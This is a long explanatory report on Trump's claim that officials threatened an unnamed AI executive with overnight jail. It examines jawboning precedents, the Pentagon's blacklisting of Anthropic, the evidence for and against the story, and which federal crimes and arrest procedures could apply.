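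Industry influence is a harder problem. Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate the company itself, much as Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord. The bill would let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act allows the same for annual compliance audits, although it bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and requires licenses for the more demanding assessments. Companies can also lobby a president, but when they lobby over a bill, outsiders can at least read the text and object. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft on state laws.

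Written rules may also fail to cover new dangers. The Hugging Face attack might count as a loss of control that OpenAI had to report, but it would not by itself prove an imminent catastrophe. Officials might have to wait until a similar swarm was much more capable before they could block it. A president who relies on general criminal law can try to respond sooner, if the conduct is a crime.

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft especially rigid because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring the Under Secretary to review the rules for safety frameworks every year. But it covers only models trained with more than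 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

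## The case that threats of jail are an abuse of power

Even someone who thinks AI needs no new rules can object to the alleged warning on civil-liberties grounds. In the United States, Congress decides what counts as a federal crime, a grand jury decides whether the evidence justifies a felony charge, and a court decides guilt. An official who threatens jail and drops the matter once the person obeys bypasses all three. He can demand things that no law requires, and no judge will review the demand because there is no case.

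An innocent executive might still give in. Even if his lawyers told him that he would almost certainly win at trial, he would first have to go through an arrest and perhaps two years of legal bills, and some investors and customers would leave before a jury heard any evidence. If an official only wanted him to delay a product, giving in would do him less harm. The official could use the same threat to make him fire a researcher, hand over users' data or stop criticizing the president, and in each case Trump could truthfully say that the person had changed.

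Lawyers call this informal coercion, or jawboning, meaning pressure that officials apply through threats instead of charges, orders or rules. The Supreme Court has dealt with it mainly in free speech cases.

### *Bantam Books* and *NRA v. Vullo*

In 1956, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The Supreme Court, quoted in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA*, said the commission had no "power to apply formal legal sanctions". It sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. It also reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions and that the local police had the lists. One wholesaler received at least 35 of these notices, and a police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask how the firm had responded. The firm withdrew the books,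 so adults could no longer buy them either.

Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the commission's system was unconstitutional censorship. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats to institute criminal proceedings". He added that by making prosecutions unnecessary, the state had also removed the safeguards of the criminal process. The civil-liberties objection to the alleged warning, which was explicit, rests on the same reasoning.

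The Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo supervised insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met privately with executives from the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had found none of these acts clearly unlawful on its own. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the justices considered the acts together, and that the private meeting affected how they understood what she did later.

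All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid claim if its allegations were true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticize a group forcefully but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", as quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). Courts ask whether a reasonable person, knowing the context, would take the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

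If Trump's account is accurate, a court would easily find a threat, but getting compensation would be much harder. In 2025, the Second Circuit ruled that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials who did not break a clearly established rule. Vullo was a state official. For federal officials, the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to allow damages suits for retaliating against speech, although a judge can still order them to stop.

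### Threats that have nothing to do with speech

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would help the executive only if the government had threatened him over speech. He would have a strong case if officials wanted him to withdraw an essay about the dangers of AI, but none under these precedents if they wanted him to stop defrauding investors or to shut down a model that was breaking into other people's computers. Publishing a model's weights would be harder to classify, because courts have treated some computer code as speech but have not settled whether weights count. Trump's account is consistent with all of these possibilities.

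The law offers less help when officials use threats to get something other than silence. Frank Robbins, a Wyoming rancher, accused federal land officials of harassing him for years because he would not give the government access across his property without payment. He also faced criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in under 30 minutes. In *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue the officials for damages, partly because judges would struggle to separate retaliation from hard bargaining. An AI executive who gave up something valuable after a threatening call could face the same obstacle.

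He would have other defenses if prosecutors charged him. Vindictive prosecution means charging someone to punish him for using a legal right. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prosecutor brought a felony charge after a prisoner appealed a misdemeanor conviction, and the Supreme Court ruled for the prisoner. Selective prosecution means singling someone out for a reason such as race, religion or political speech. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant needs some evidence that the government did not prosecute similar people before he can see the prosecutors' files. That would be difficult for the head of a leading AI company, since very few people are in a similar position. Both defenses require a charge, so an executive who gives in the night before he would be arrested cannot use them.

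### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Trump's anecdote does not include enough facts to apply these rules, but there is an extensive court record of the administration's pressure on Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California described the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

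On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noticed that these threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth would have treated the company as a danger in one case and as essential in the other.

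Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic had "better get their act together" and help during the phase-out, or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, and it would face "major civil and criminal consequences".

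This post is the closest documented precedent for the alleged warning. Trump threatened an AI company with criminal consequences to get something from it, and he named no crime. Being unhelpful to a departing customer isn't normally criminal, though willfully defying an order under the Defense Production Act can be. Unlike the jail story, the post has a date, a named target, exact wording and a loosely stated demand, and Anthropic could show it to a judge.

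About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on August 27. On September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
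|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 military procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the government owed it a chance beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
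| Did the law allow the designation? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |

Lin relied partly on *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. She found evidence of the government's motive in what officials wrote. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Emil Michael, in a Pentagon memo justifying the designation, objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Michael also emailed Amodei about a contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that officials would be so eager to reach a deal with a company they really suspected of sabotage.

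Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, drew the opposite conclusion from the timeline. The Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million contract award in July 2025, even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted against the company only after the talks broke down. Katsas concluded that Anthropic's refusal to agree caused the Pentagon's action, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

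Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not provoke the Pentagon, but it does less to explain why Michael held the company's public statements against it in his memo. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued in March that refusing contract terms may not be speech, but that a retaliation claim could still succeed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without deciding the speech question. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

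The rulings also covered different actions. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government itself called the designations "distinct agency actions". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The fear that Claude might fail during a military operation can explain why the Pentagon would stop using it, but doesn't easily explain why a company that supplies the army with boots should stop using Claude for its payroll.

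Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That is a serious argument about procurement, but it does not justify threatening the supplier with criminal consequences.

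Anthropic had broad support in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, supported Anthropic in the appeals court. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

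The dispute makes a threat from this administration more believable to other executives. Anthropic told Lin that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company. Lin temporarily blocked the measures after four weeks, but her final ruling took six months. The Super Intelligence Force also chose Michael to build its early-warning system for labs. A company deciding whether to tell him about a dangerous incident may remember that he once cited a lab's public statements as evidence of a security risk.

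### Zuckerberg and the foreign-agent notice

Trump had threatened a technology executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with prison before returning to office. In his book *Save America*, published in September 2024, he accused Zuckerberg of plotting against him in the 2020 election and warned that he would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal in the 2024 election. Zuckerberg and his wife had donated about $400 million in 2020 to help local offices run the election, and many Republicans believed the donations had favored the Democrats. Trump was a candidate when the book came out, with no power to prosecute anyone, and he limited the threat to illegal acts.

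In January 2025, shortly before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. A reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, and he answered, "Probably." In 穗城流年's translation of the jail story, Trump likewise accepted an interviewer's suggestion that a threat had worked. Trump may just have been taking credit for Meta's decision, since Zuckerberg said he wanted to restore free expression. But if fear of prosecution did influence Meta, it affected how the company handled political speech, which is close to the issue in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*.

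Critics also point to the Justice Department's notice of September 16, 2026, about registering as a foreign agent. Hampton reports that it covered "public demonstrations designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power". The journalist Ken Klippenstein linked it to Trump's posts two days earlier and argued that its real targets were ordinary Americans. He had some reason to worry, because Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department in June to investigate foreign influence behind the opposition to data centers.

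The notice is still much weaker evidence than the Anthropic dispute. It named nobody and did not mention AI, and someone who opposes a data center on her own behalf has no duty to register. Foreign agents can't account for most of the opposition, since a Gallup survey that Hampton cites found 71% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed a data center in their area. But the notice could discourage a protester who doesn't know the law and has just read the president's warning to "Traitors".

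### Lawful warnings and presidential power

Trump's defenders can reply that officials warn suspects all the time. Federal prosecutors send "target letters" to people they expect to charge, giving the recipients a chance to hire a lawyer or tell their side of the story. Even in *Bantam Books*, Brennan wrote that police may keep up informal contact with suspects if they genuinely want to help them obey the law and avoid prosecution. In *Vullo*, the Court also left regulators free to penalize real violations, as The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* points out.

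The Supreme Court has allowed even very harsh threats. Kentucky charged Paul Hayes with forging a check for $88.30. The prosecutor offered him five years in prison if he pleaded guilty and warned that he would otherwise seek a life sentence under a repeat-offender law. Hayes refused, and the prosecutor carried out the threat. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the Court upheld the life sentence by five votes to four because the prosecutor had probable cause (enough evidence to justify the charge) and Hayes was free to refuse the deal.

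A private warning can also be kinder than a charge. If the AI executive had committed a crime without malice, as Trump seemed to believe, an arrest might have ended his career over a mistake. Instead, he apparently kept his job, and the public still doesn't know his name.

This defense works only if officials had evidence of a crime and asked the executive only to obey the law. If there was no crime, the threat of arrest was a bluff. Hayes knew the charge and the statute and had a lawyer, but Trump mentioned no statute, and a person who expects to be in jail by morning has little time to get legal advice.

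Trump's defenders can also cite *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from his prosecution over the 2020 election. Prosecutors alleged that he had pressed Justice Department officials to support false claims of fraud and had threatened to replace the acting attorney general. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that he had absolute immunity from prosecution for those discussions. Chief Justice John Roberts treated decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute as a core power of the executive branch. Under the ruling, an allegation that the president wanted a sham investigation does not remove the immunity.

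If Trump told the attorney general to have someone warn the executive, prosecutors therefore almost certainly could not charge Trump for that instruction. The ruling also weakens the custom of keeping the White House out of individual criminal cases, which administrations of both parties generally followed after Watergate. That custom was never a law, and Congress would now find it harder to make it one.

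The ruling does not settle whether the warning was lawful. The immunity belongs to the president, so it does not automatically protect the official who made the call. An arrest would still require probable cause, and a judge could still dismiss a vindictive charge. The justices also did not decide whether a president who personally phones a private citizen is using a core power. They sent back to the trial court the parts of the case about Trump's dealings with state officials and private individuals.

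*Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) also bars the executive from suing Trump for damages over an official act. The executive could ask a court to order other officials to stop threatening him, as Anthropic did when it challenged the Pentagon, but he would have to come forward and describe what they told him.

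## Whether the warning happened and who received it

Nobody has publicly said that they received or delivered the alleged warning. As of December 5, 2026, neither the White House, the Justice Department nor any large AI company appears to have publicly confirmed or denied Trump's story, and Trump does not appear to have told it again. The only evidence for it is what he said in one interview.

The White House and the Justice Department did not immediately respond to Business Insider's requests for comment, according to Radar Digital's *Trump reports arrest threat to AI company executive* (2026). That usually means only that no answer had arrived by publication, so it isn't a denial or a refusal to comment. None of the coverage includes an answer from an AI company. Reporters spoke to Trump on the night of the broadcast, but Yildirim mentions only their questions about another story, an alleged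 case of Chinese espionage.

On November 10, Radar Digital wrote that nobody had independently confirmed the executive's identity, the misconduct or the threat itself. Two days later, Off Investigation's *Quand Trump souhaitait envoyer le patron d’un géant de l’IA en prison* (2026), apparently one of the last articles on the subject, still reported only that Trump claimed to have made the threat. At least eight outlets and bloggers covered the story in English, Chinese and French, but they all relied on the same interview, so their number doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. The video and transcripts from CBS News can prove what Trump told Douthat, but not what an official told an executive.

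### How much the silence means

An executive who received such a call would have good reason to keep quiet, because confirming it would reveal to investors, customers and staff that someone had reported him to the government and that officials had talked about jailing him. The Justice Department generally declines to confirm or deny investigations. If White House aides knew the story was false, they would be reluctant to contradict the president in public.

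The silence is therefore only weak evidence against the story. Suppose there is a 70% chance that everyone involved would have kept a real warning secret for these four weeks, and a 95% chance that nobody would have convincingly denied an invented one. Starting from even odds, the chance that the warning was real would then be about 42%. Both percentages are guesses, but the result falls far below 50% only if a real warning would have been very hard to keep secret.

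Keeping such a warning secret might have been fairly hard. The person who reported the executive, the caller, the caller's superiors and probably the executive's lawyers would all know something about it. If the executive "totally changed everything", some of his employees must have carried out the changes, even if he never told them why. Confidential documents from AI companies do reach the press, as Anthropic's draft bill did in October. But a journalist looking into Trump's story doesn't know which company to ask about, or even what year the warning supposedly happened.

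The story is also hard to disprove without the executive's name. If one company said that none of its leaders had received a threat, the call could still have gone to another company. Even if every large AI company denied it, the executive might not have told his company's spokesperson about the call.

### Three readings of the story

The warning may have happened roughly as Trump described it, he may have exaggerated a milder conversation, or there may have been no such conversation. Each possibility would leave somewhat different evidence.

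| Reading | What one would expect | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| It happened roughly as told | A caller, a tip and an abrupt change at a large AI company | None of these, though the administration has openly threatened an AI company before |
| Trump exaggerated a milder contact | A real conversation about a problem, details that shift in the telling, and perhaps a softer version from aides | Two wordings of the warning in one interview, and many official contacts with AI companies, but no softer version |
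| It did not happen | No caller or records, and few details that anyone could check | No caller or records, and few details that anyone could check |

The absence of evidence in the last row fits an invented story, but it is only weak evidence that the story was invented, because a real secret call could also leave no public evidence.

The best argument that something happened is that Trump publicly threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences in February without naming a crime, so his officials could plausibly have said something similar in private. His remark that the executive probably meant no harm also suggests that something happened. It makes the threat look excessive and the story less impressive, so it would be an odd detail to invent. But he may have included it only to avoid offending an industry whose leaders had signed his accord five weeks earlier.

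The wording of the warning is the least believable part. Officials who planned to arrest someone in the morning would have little reason to tell him the night before, when he could still delete files or leave the country. A joke about orange clothes followed by an order to kiss the children sounds more like Trump telling a story to an audience than a prosecutor talking to a suspect. An official might have said that the conduct could be a crime and that the company should stop at once. Trump could easily have turned that into "tomorrow morning you are going to jail" when he retold it.

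Trump also often talks about jailing people. Fortune (2024) lists several examples besides his threat against Zuckerberg. In a 2016 debate he told Hillary Clinton that she would "be in jail" if he won, and at a rally in October 2022 he called for jailing a journalist to make them reveal a source. His administration never charged Clinton. This habit makes it more likely that he or his staff would threaten an executive with jail, but also that he would add jail to a story about a tense but ordinary phone call.

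The most likely of the three explanations, though only slightly, therefore seems to be that Trump exaggerated a real contact. This requires only that an official once warned an AI company about its conduct and that Trump later overstated what happened. However, nobody has identified such a contact, and the evidence for this explanation is mostly how Trump has behaved at other times.

Congress might be able to settle the matter. From January, Democratic committee chairs could ask the attorney general under oath whether anyone in the Justice Department made the call, and could demand records of it. A prosecutor or FBI agent would be more likely than a White House aide to have left a written record. The department might refuse to answer, particularly if there is an open case.

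### Other private conversations Trump has described

Trump told a very similar story about French President Emmanuel Macron in January 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he had told Macron to raise the price of prescription drugs in France, so that Americans would no longer pay so much more than the French. In Trump's account, Macron refused, then gave in after Trump threatened a 25% tariff on French goods and a 100% tariff on wine and champagne.

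The French presidency replied on X that Macron does not set drug prices, that the social security system regulates them, and that they had remained stable. It attached an animated image of Trump with the words "fake news". The presidency disputed the result of the alleged threat but did not address whether Trump had made one. He may well have, since he often threatens tariffs in public.

That leaves Trump's account of Macron giving in as the doubtful part. The equivalent claim in the AI story is that the executive "totally changed everything". Nobody can check that claim the way they could check the price of a medicine in a French pharmacy, because Trump did not name the executive or the company, or say which practice changed.

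Two cases from 2017 fit the idea of exaggeration even better. Trump told The Wall Street Journal that the head of the Boy Scouts had called him to say that his speech at their national gathering was the greatest ever made to them. The Boy Scouts said they knew of no such call, and their chief executive had apologized to people offended by the speech. Trump also said that Mexico's president, Enrique Peña Nieto, had called to praise his border policy. Mexico's government said there had been no call, but that the two men had discussed migration at a summit in Germany that July.

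Trump's press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, then conceded that neither phone call had taken place. She said that several Boy Scout leaders had praised the speech in person and that Trump had also spoken with Peña Nieto in person. If she was right, Trump had described real conversations as phone calls and, at least in the Boy Scouts' case, probably exaggerated the praise. The White House corrected him within days because the other party to each supposed call had publicly contradicted him.

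These cases are a good reason not to accept the details of the AI story on Trump's word alone. They don't show how often his accounts are wrong, because journalists mostly investigate the ones that somebody disputes. The cases also involve people and organizations that Trump named, who could answer him. He didn't name the AI executive, which removed the most likely source of a correction, whether or not he intended to.

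### Guessing from a wife and children

Yildirim and Wilkins both tried to narrow down who the executive was by ruling out well-known technology leaders whose families did not seem to match Trump's mention of a wife and children. Yildirim wrote only that "one could reason" this way, and Wilkins called any further narrowing "pure guesswork".

Even ruling people out based on the quote is unreliable. "Kiss your wife and children good night" sounds like a line from a gangster film, and an official could say it without knowing anything about the listener's family. Trump could also have added it himself. His first wording of the warning did not mention children, so someone relying on that version would rule out a different set of people.

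The family details can help identify the executive only if Trump repeated them accurately. If he exaggerated a milder call, they are among the details he is most likely to have added. If there was no call, there is nobody to identify.

Both articles also focus on famous people, mostly chief executives, but a "leader" could be a president, a finance chief, a head of research or a founder who sits on the board. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord has ten such people, there are already 60 possibilities, most of them unknown to the public. Many presumably have a spouse and children. It's also unclear which companies count, since Wilkins considers someone from a company better known for its phones than its AI.

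Yildirim states that one of the executives has no children, while Wilkins says he may or may not. At least one of the two writers was therefore relying on incomplete information about the executive's family, and readers who repeat the reasoning online will rarely check it. A wrong guess would also do harm, because the public would be told that an innocent person had nearly gone to jail.

### The September post about Amodei

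In a September 14 post, Trump named Amodei as his example of bad or potentially bad conduct. This is his only public statement that might connect a name to the story, and Yildirim could not tell whether Trump meant the same incident.

In both accounts, however, the administration learns of bad conduct in AI and stops it. "Potentially bad" would fit someone who caused a problem without malice, and Trump's complaint that Amodei was now pretending to be an angel implies that Amodei's behavior had changed, at least on the surface.

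But Trump did not mention a phone call, a tip or jail when he wrote about Amodei. He also referred to "people" in the plural, so the jail story could have involved somebody else even if it was one of the cases he had in mind.

The endings also differ. The executive in the interview gives in after one call, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the government and was still fighting in court in October. Wilkins quotes a Reddit user who thought the executive had to be Amodei because everyone else had "bent the knee". That reasoning doesn't fit Trump's story, in which the executive gives in overnight. Amodei could have yielded on one matter while resisting on another, but nothing public suggests that he did so after a threat of jail.

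Trump's refusal to give a name is harder to interpret. He had attacked Amodei by name in September, so he would have had less reason to protect him in November. But Amodei had signed the accord by then, and Trump may not have wanted to reopen the quarrel. No published evidence ties Amodei or any other named person to the alleged warning.

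## What crime it could have been and how a federal arrest works

To jail the executive, federal prosecutors would have needed evidence that he had broken a specific federal law, not just that he had done "something bad with AI." Several laws could apply to the leader of an AI company, and Congress passed all of them before today's AI models existed.

| Offense | Statute | State of mind | Longest prison term for a first offense |
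|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Intent to defraud | 20 years, or 30 if it affects a financial institution |
| Securities fraud | 18 U.S.C. 1348; 15 U.S.C. 78j(b) and 78ff | Intent to defraud | 25 years under the first law, 20 under the second |
| Computer intrusion | 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Intentional access without permission, or intent to cause damage | 1 to 10 years in most cases, and up to life if intentional damage leads to a death |
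| Export-control violations | 50 U.S.C. 4819 | Willfulness, meaning knowledge that the conduct is illegal | 20 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | 18 U.S.C. 1832 and 1831 | Knowing theft, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner | 10 years, or 15 if it is meant to help a foreign government |
| Distributing child sexual abuse material | 18 U.S.C. 2252A | Knowledge | 20 years, with a minimum of 5 |
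| False statements to the government | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowledge and willfulness | 5 years in most cases |

Judges rarely impose the maximum. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, faced up to 20 years on each of four fraud counts and received a total of 11 years and three months.

### How an AI executive could break these laws

Fraud is probably the easiest of these crimes to imagine. If an executive sought investors' money by telling them that a model had passed safety tests it had failed, prosecutors could charge him with wire fraud, and also with securities fraud if he was selling shares. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought both charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They accused him of raising more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the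 Philippines were completing them by hand.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would cover an executive who ordered an AI agent to break into a competitor's servers. It probably would not cover an executive whose agent broke in during a test that everyone expected to stay inside the company, because the law requires someone to intend the access. Simple intrusion is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, or five years if the intruder did it to make money.

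Export controls have already led to the arrest of a senior figure in the AI business, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors accused him and two other men of diverting servers with restricted AI chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors say the men used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Agents arrested Liaw and another defendant the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, while the third remained a fugitive. Jay Clayton, who now chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, was the US attorney in charge of the case, but nothing connects the case to Trump's story.

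Trade secret cases more often involve employees than company leaders. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while he was building a startup in China. But a chief executive who hired a rival's researcher and knowingly used the files she brought could face the same charge.

The law on child sexual abuse material also covers computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child. An executive would not be guilty merely because users had made such images with his company's model. His legal risk would be much greater if he learned that the product was distributing them and deliberately kept it running.

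Lying to the government about something important to its work can be a felony, even if the speaker is not under oath. If the official who made the alleged call had asked what happened and the executive had lied, the executive could have committed this crime during the call, even if his earlier conduct was legal. The same law would apply to a lab that sent a false incident report to the Super Intelligence Force, but it would not normally punish a lab for reporting late under a voluntary arrangement.

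### Whether unsafe AI development is itself a crime

No federal statute appears to make it a crime to develop or release an unsafe AI model. Many states punish people who recklessly endanger others, but federal prosecutors generally cannot enforce state law, and Congress has never passed a general law against reckless endangerment. Federal manslaughter law applies mainly in places under direct federal control, such as military bases. California's SB 53 has no prison terms, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act.

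Federal law covers some of the disasters that people fear from AI. Someone who knowingly helps an organization develop a biological weapon can go to prison for life. An executive could face a very long sentence if he knew that a customer was using a model for this purpose and kept helping. But he probably would not have committed a federal crime by releasing a model that might someday help a stranger build a weapon, even if most experts thought the release was reckless.

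This is a serious weakness in Trump's argument that existing criminal law is enough. Prosecutors have strong tools against people who lie, steal or break in, but most of the AI safety debate is about companies that take risks openly and in good faith. If the executive in Trump's story had planned to release a dangerous model, and had not lied about it, officials might have had no charge to bring.

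### Why Trump's doubt about malice matters

Trump believes the person probably wasn't malicious, but the person could still be guilty of a crime. None of the offenses in the table requires malice in the ordinary sense of a wish to hurt somebody. A founder who lies to investors to save his company still intends to deceive them, even if he expects to make them rich. An exporter can willfully break the law for money without wishing the United States any harm.

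But Trump may have meant that the person had made an honest mistake, in which case most of these offenses would not apply. An executive who did not know that his company's agents were breaking into other people's computers did not intend the break-ins, and officials would have had no legal basis for jailing him over them. Trump's remark could also describe a deliberate crime by someone who meant well.

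An executive can't protect himself by deliberately avoiding the facts, because courts treat willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. If engineers kept telling an executive that an agent was attacking outside systems, and he told them to stop sending him the logs, a jury could find that he knew about the attacks.

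An executive can be guilty under a few federal laws without intending or knowing about the violation. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found more a few months later. Park said he had assigned the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him of five misdemeanors under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

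The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors needed to prove only that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The punishment can include jail. Two egg company executives, Austin "Jack" DeCoster and his son Peter, were each sentenced to three months after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

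No similar law covers AI in general. If one applied to AI safety, a warning to the head of a lab would make much more sense, because he could be guilty simply for leaving a known danger uncorrected. The doctrine could apply to an AI company that sold diagnostic software, since the food and drug law also regulates medical devices. The maximum prison sentence under that law is one year for a first offense without intent to defraud.

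### From a tip on Monday to a cell on Tuesday

Suppose an employee of an AI company walks into an FBI office at 10 a.m. on a Monday. She has emails and shipping papers showing that an executive sold restricted servers to a buyer in China and listed Malaysia as the destination. The first shipment left last week. Could the executive be in jail by Tuesday morning?

The agents first need probable cause to believe that he committed a crime, which takes much less evidence than a conviction. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and predicting how they would travel to Florida and back. The Supreme Court held that the letter wasn't enough alone but was enough once the police had confirmed much of what it predicted. The employee is a better source than the anonymous writer because she has given her name and brought documents. By late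 afternoon, the agents could have confirmed with the Commerce Department that the company had no export license and with the shipping company that the servers had left.

A prosecutor then drafts a criminal complaint, a short written statement of the facts and the law that the executive allegedly broke. An export case normally also needs approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division. An agent swears to the complaint before a magistrate judge, who handles the early stages of federal cases. The agent can do this by telephone or electronically, so it could happen at 9 p.m. on Monday. If the judge finds probable cause, she can issue an arrest warrant immediately.

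If agents came to the executive's home at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, they would normally need a warrant to go in and arrest him. They could arrest him in a public place without one if they had probable cause to believe he had committed a felony. After the arrest, they would take him to be photographed and fingerprinted, and then to a cell at the courthouse, which would make Trump's "tomorrow morning you are going to jail" literally true.

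The agents must bring him before a magistrate judge without unnecessary delay, which would probably mean Tuesday afternoon. At this first appearance, the judge tells him the charge and his rights to a lawyer and to remain silent. If the agents had arrested him without a warrant, a judge would also have to decide whether they had probable cause, normally within 48 hours.

The judge then decides whether he goes home. Under 18 U.S.C. 3142, she can detain him only if no set of conditions would reasonably assure that he returns to court and does not endanger anyone. Those conditions might include giving up his passport, posting a bond, wearing an ankle monitor and not talking to witnesses. To get a detention hearing on a typical fraud or export charge, prosecutors have to argue that there is a serious risk that he will flee, obstruct justice or threaten a witness. If the charge is distributing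 child sexual abuse material, the law presumes that the defendant should stay in custody, and he has to produce evidence to the contrary.

Prosecutors can usually ask for up to three business days to prepare for the detention hearing, and the executive would stay in custody in the meantime, possibly until Friday. His lawyers could ask for up to five days, but he would presumably want to get out sooner. Prosecutors would need clear and convincing evidence to keep him in jail as a danger to others, but courts accept a lower standard of proof for the risk of flight.

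Judges often release wealthy defendants with no criminal record before trial. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, arrived in the United States in December 2022 to face charges over one of the largest frauds in the country's history. The next day, a judge released him on a $250 million bond to live with his parents. Eight months later, before his trial, a judge sent him to jail after finding probable cause to believe he had tried to tamper with witnesses.

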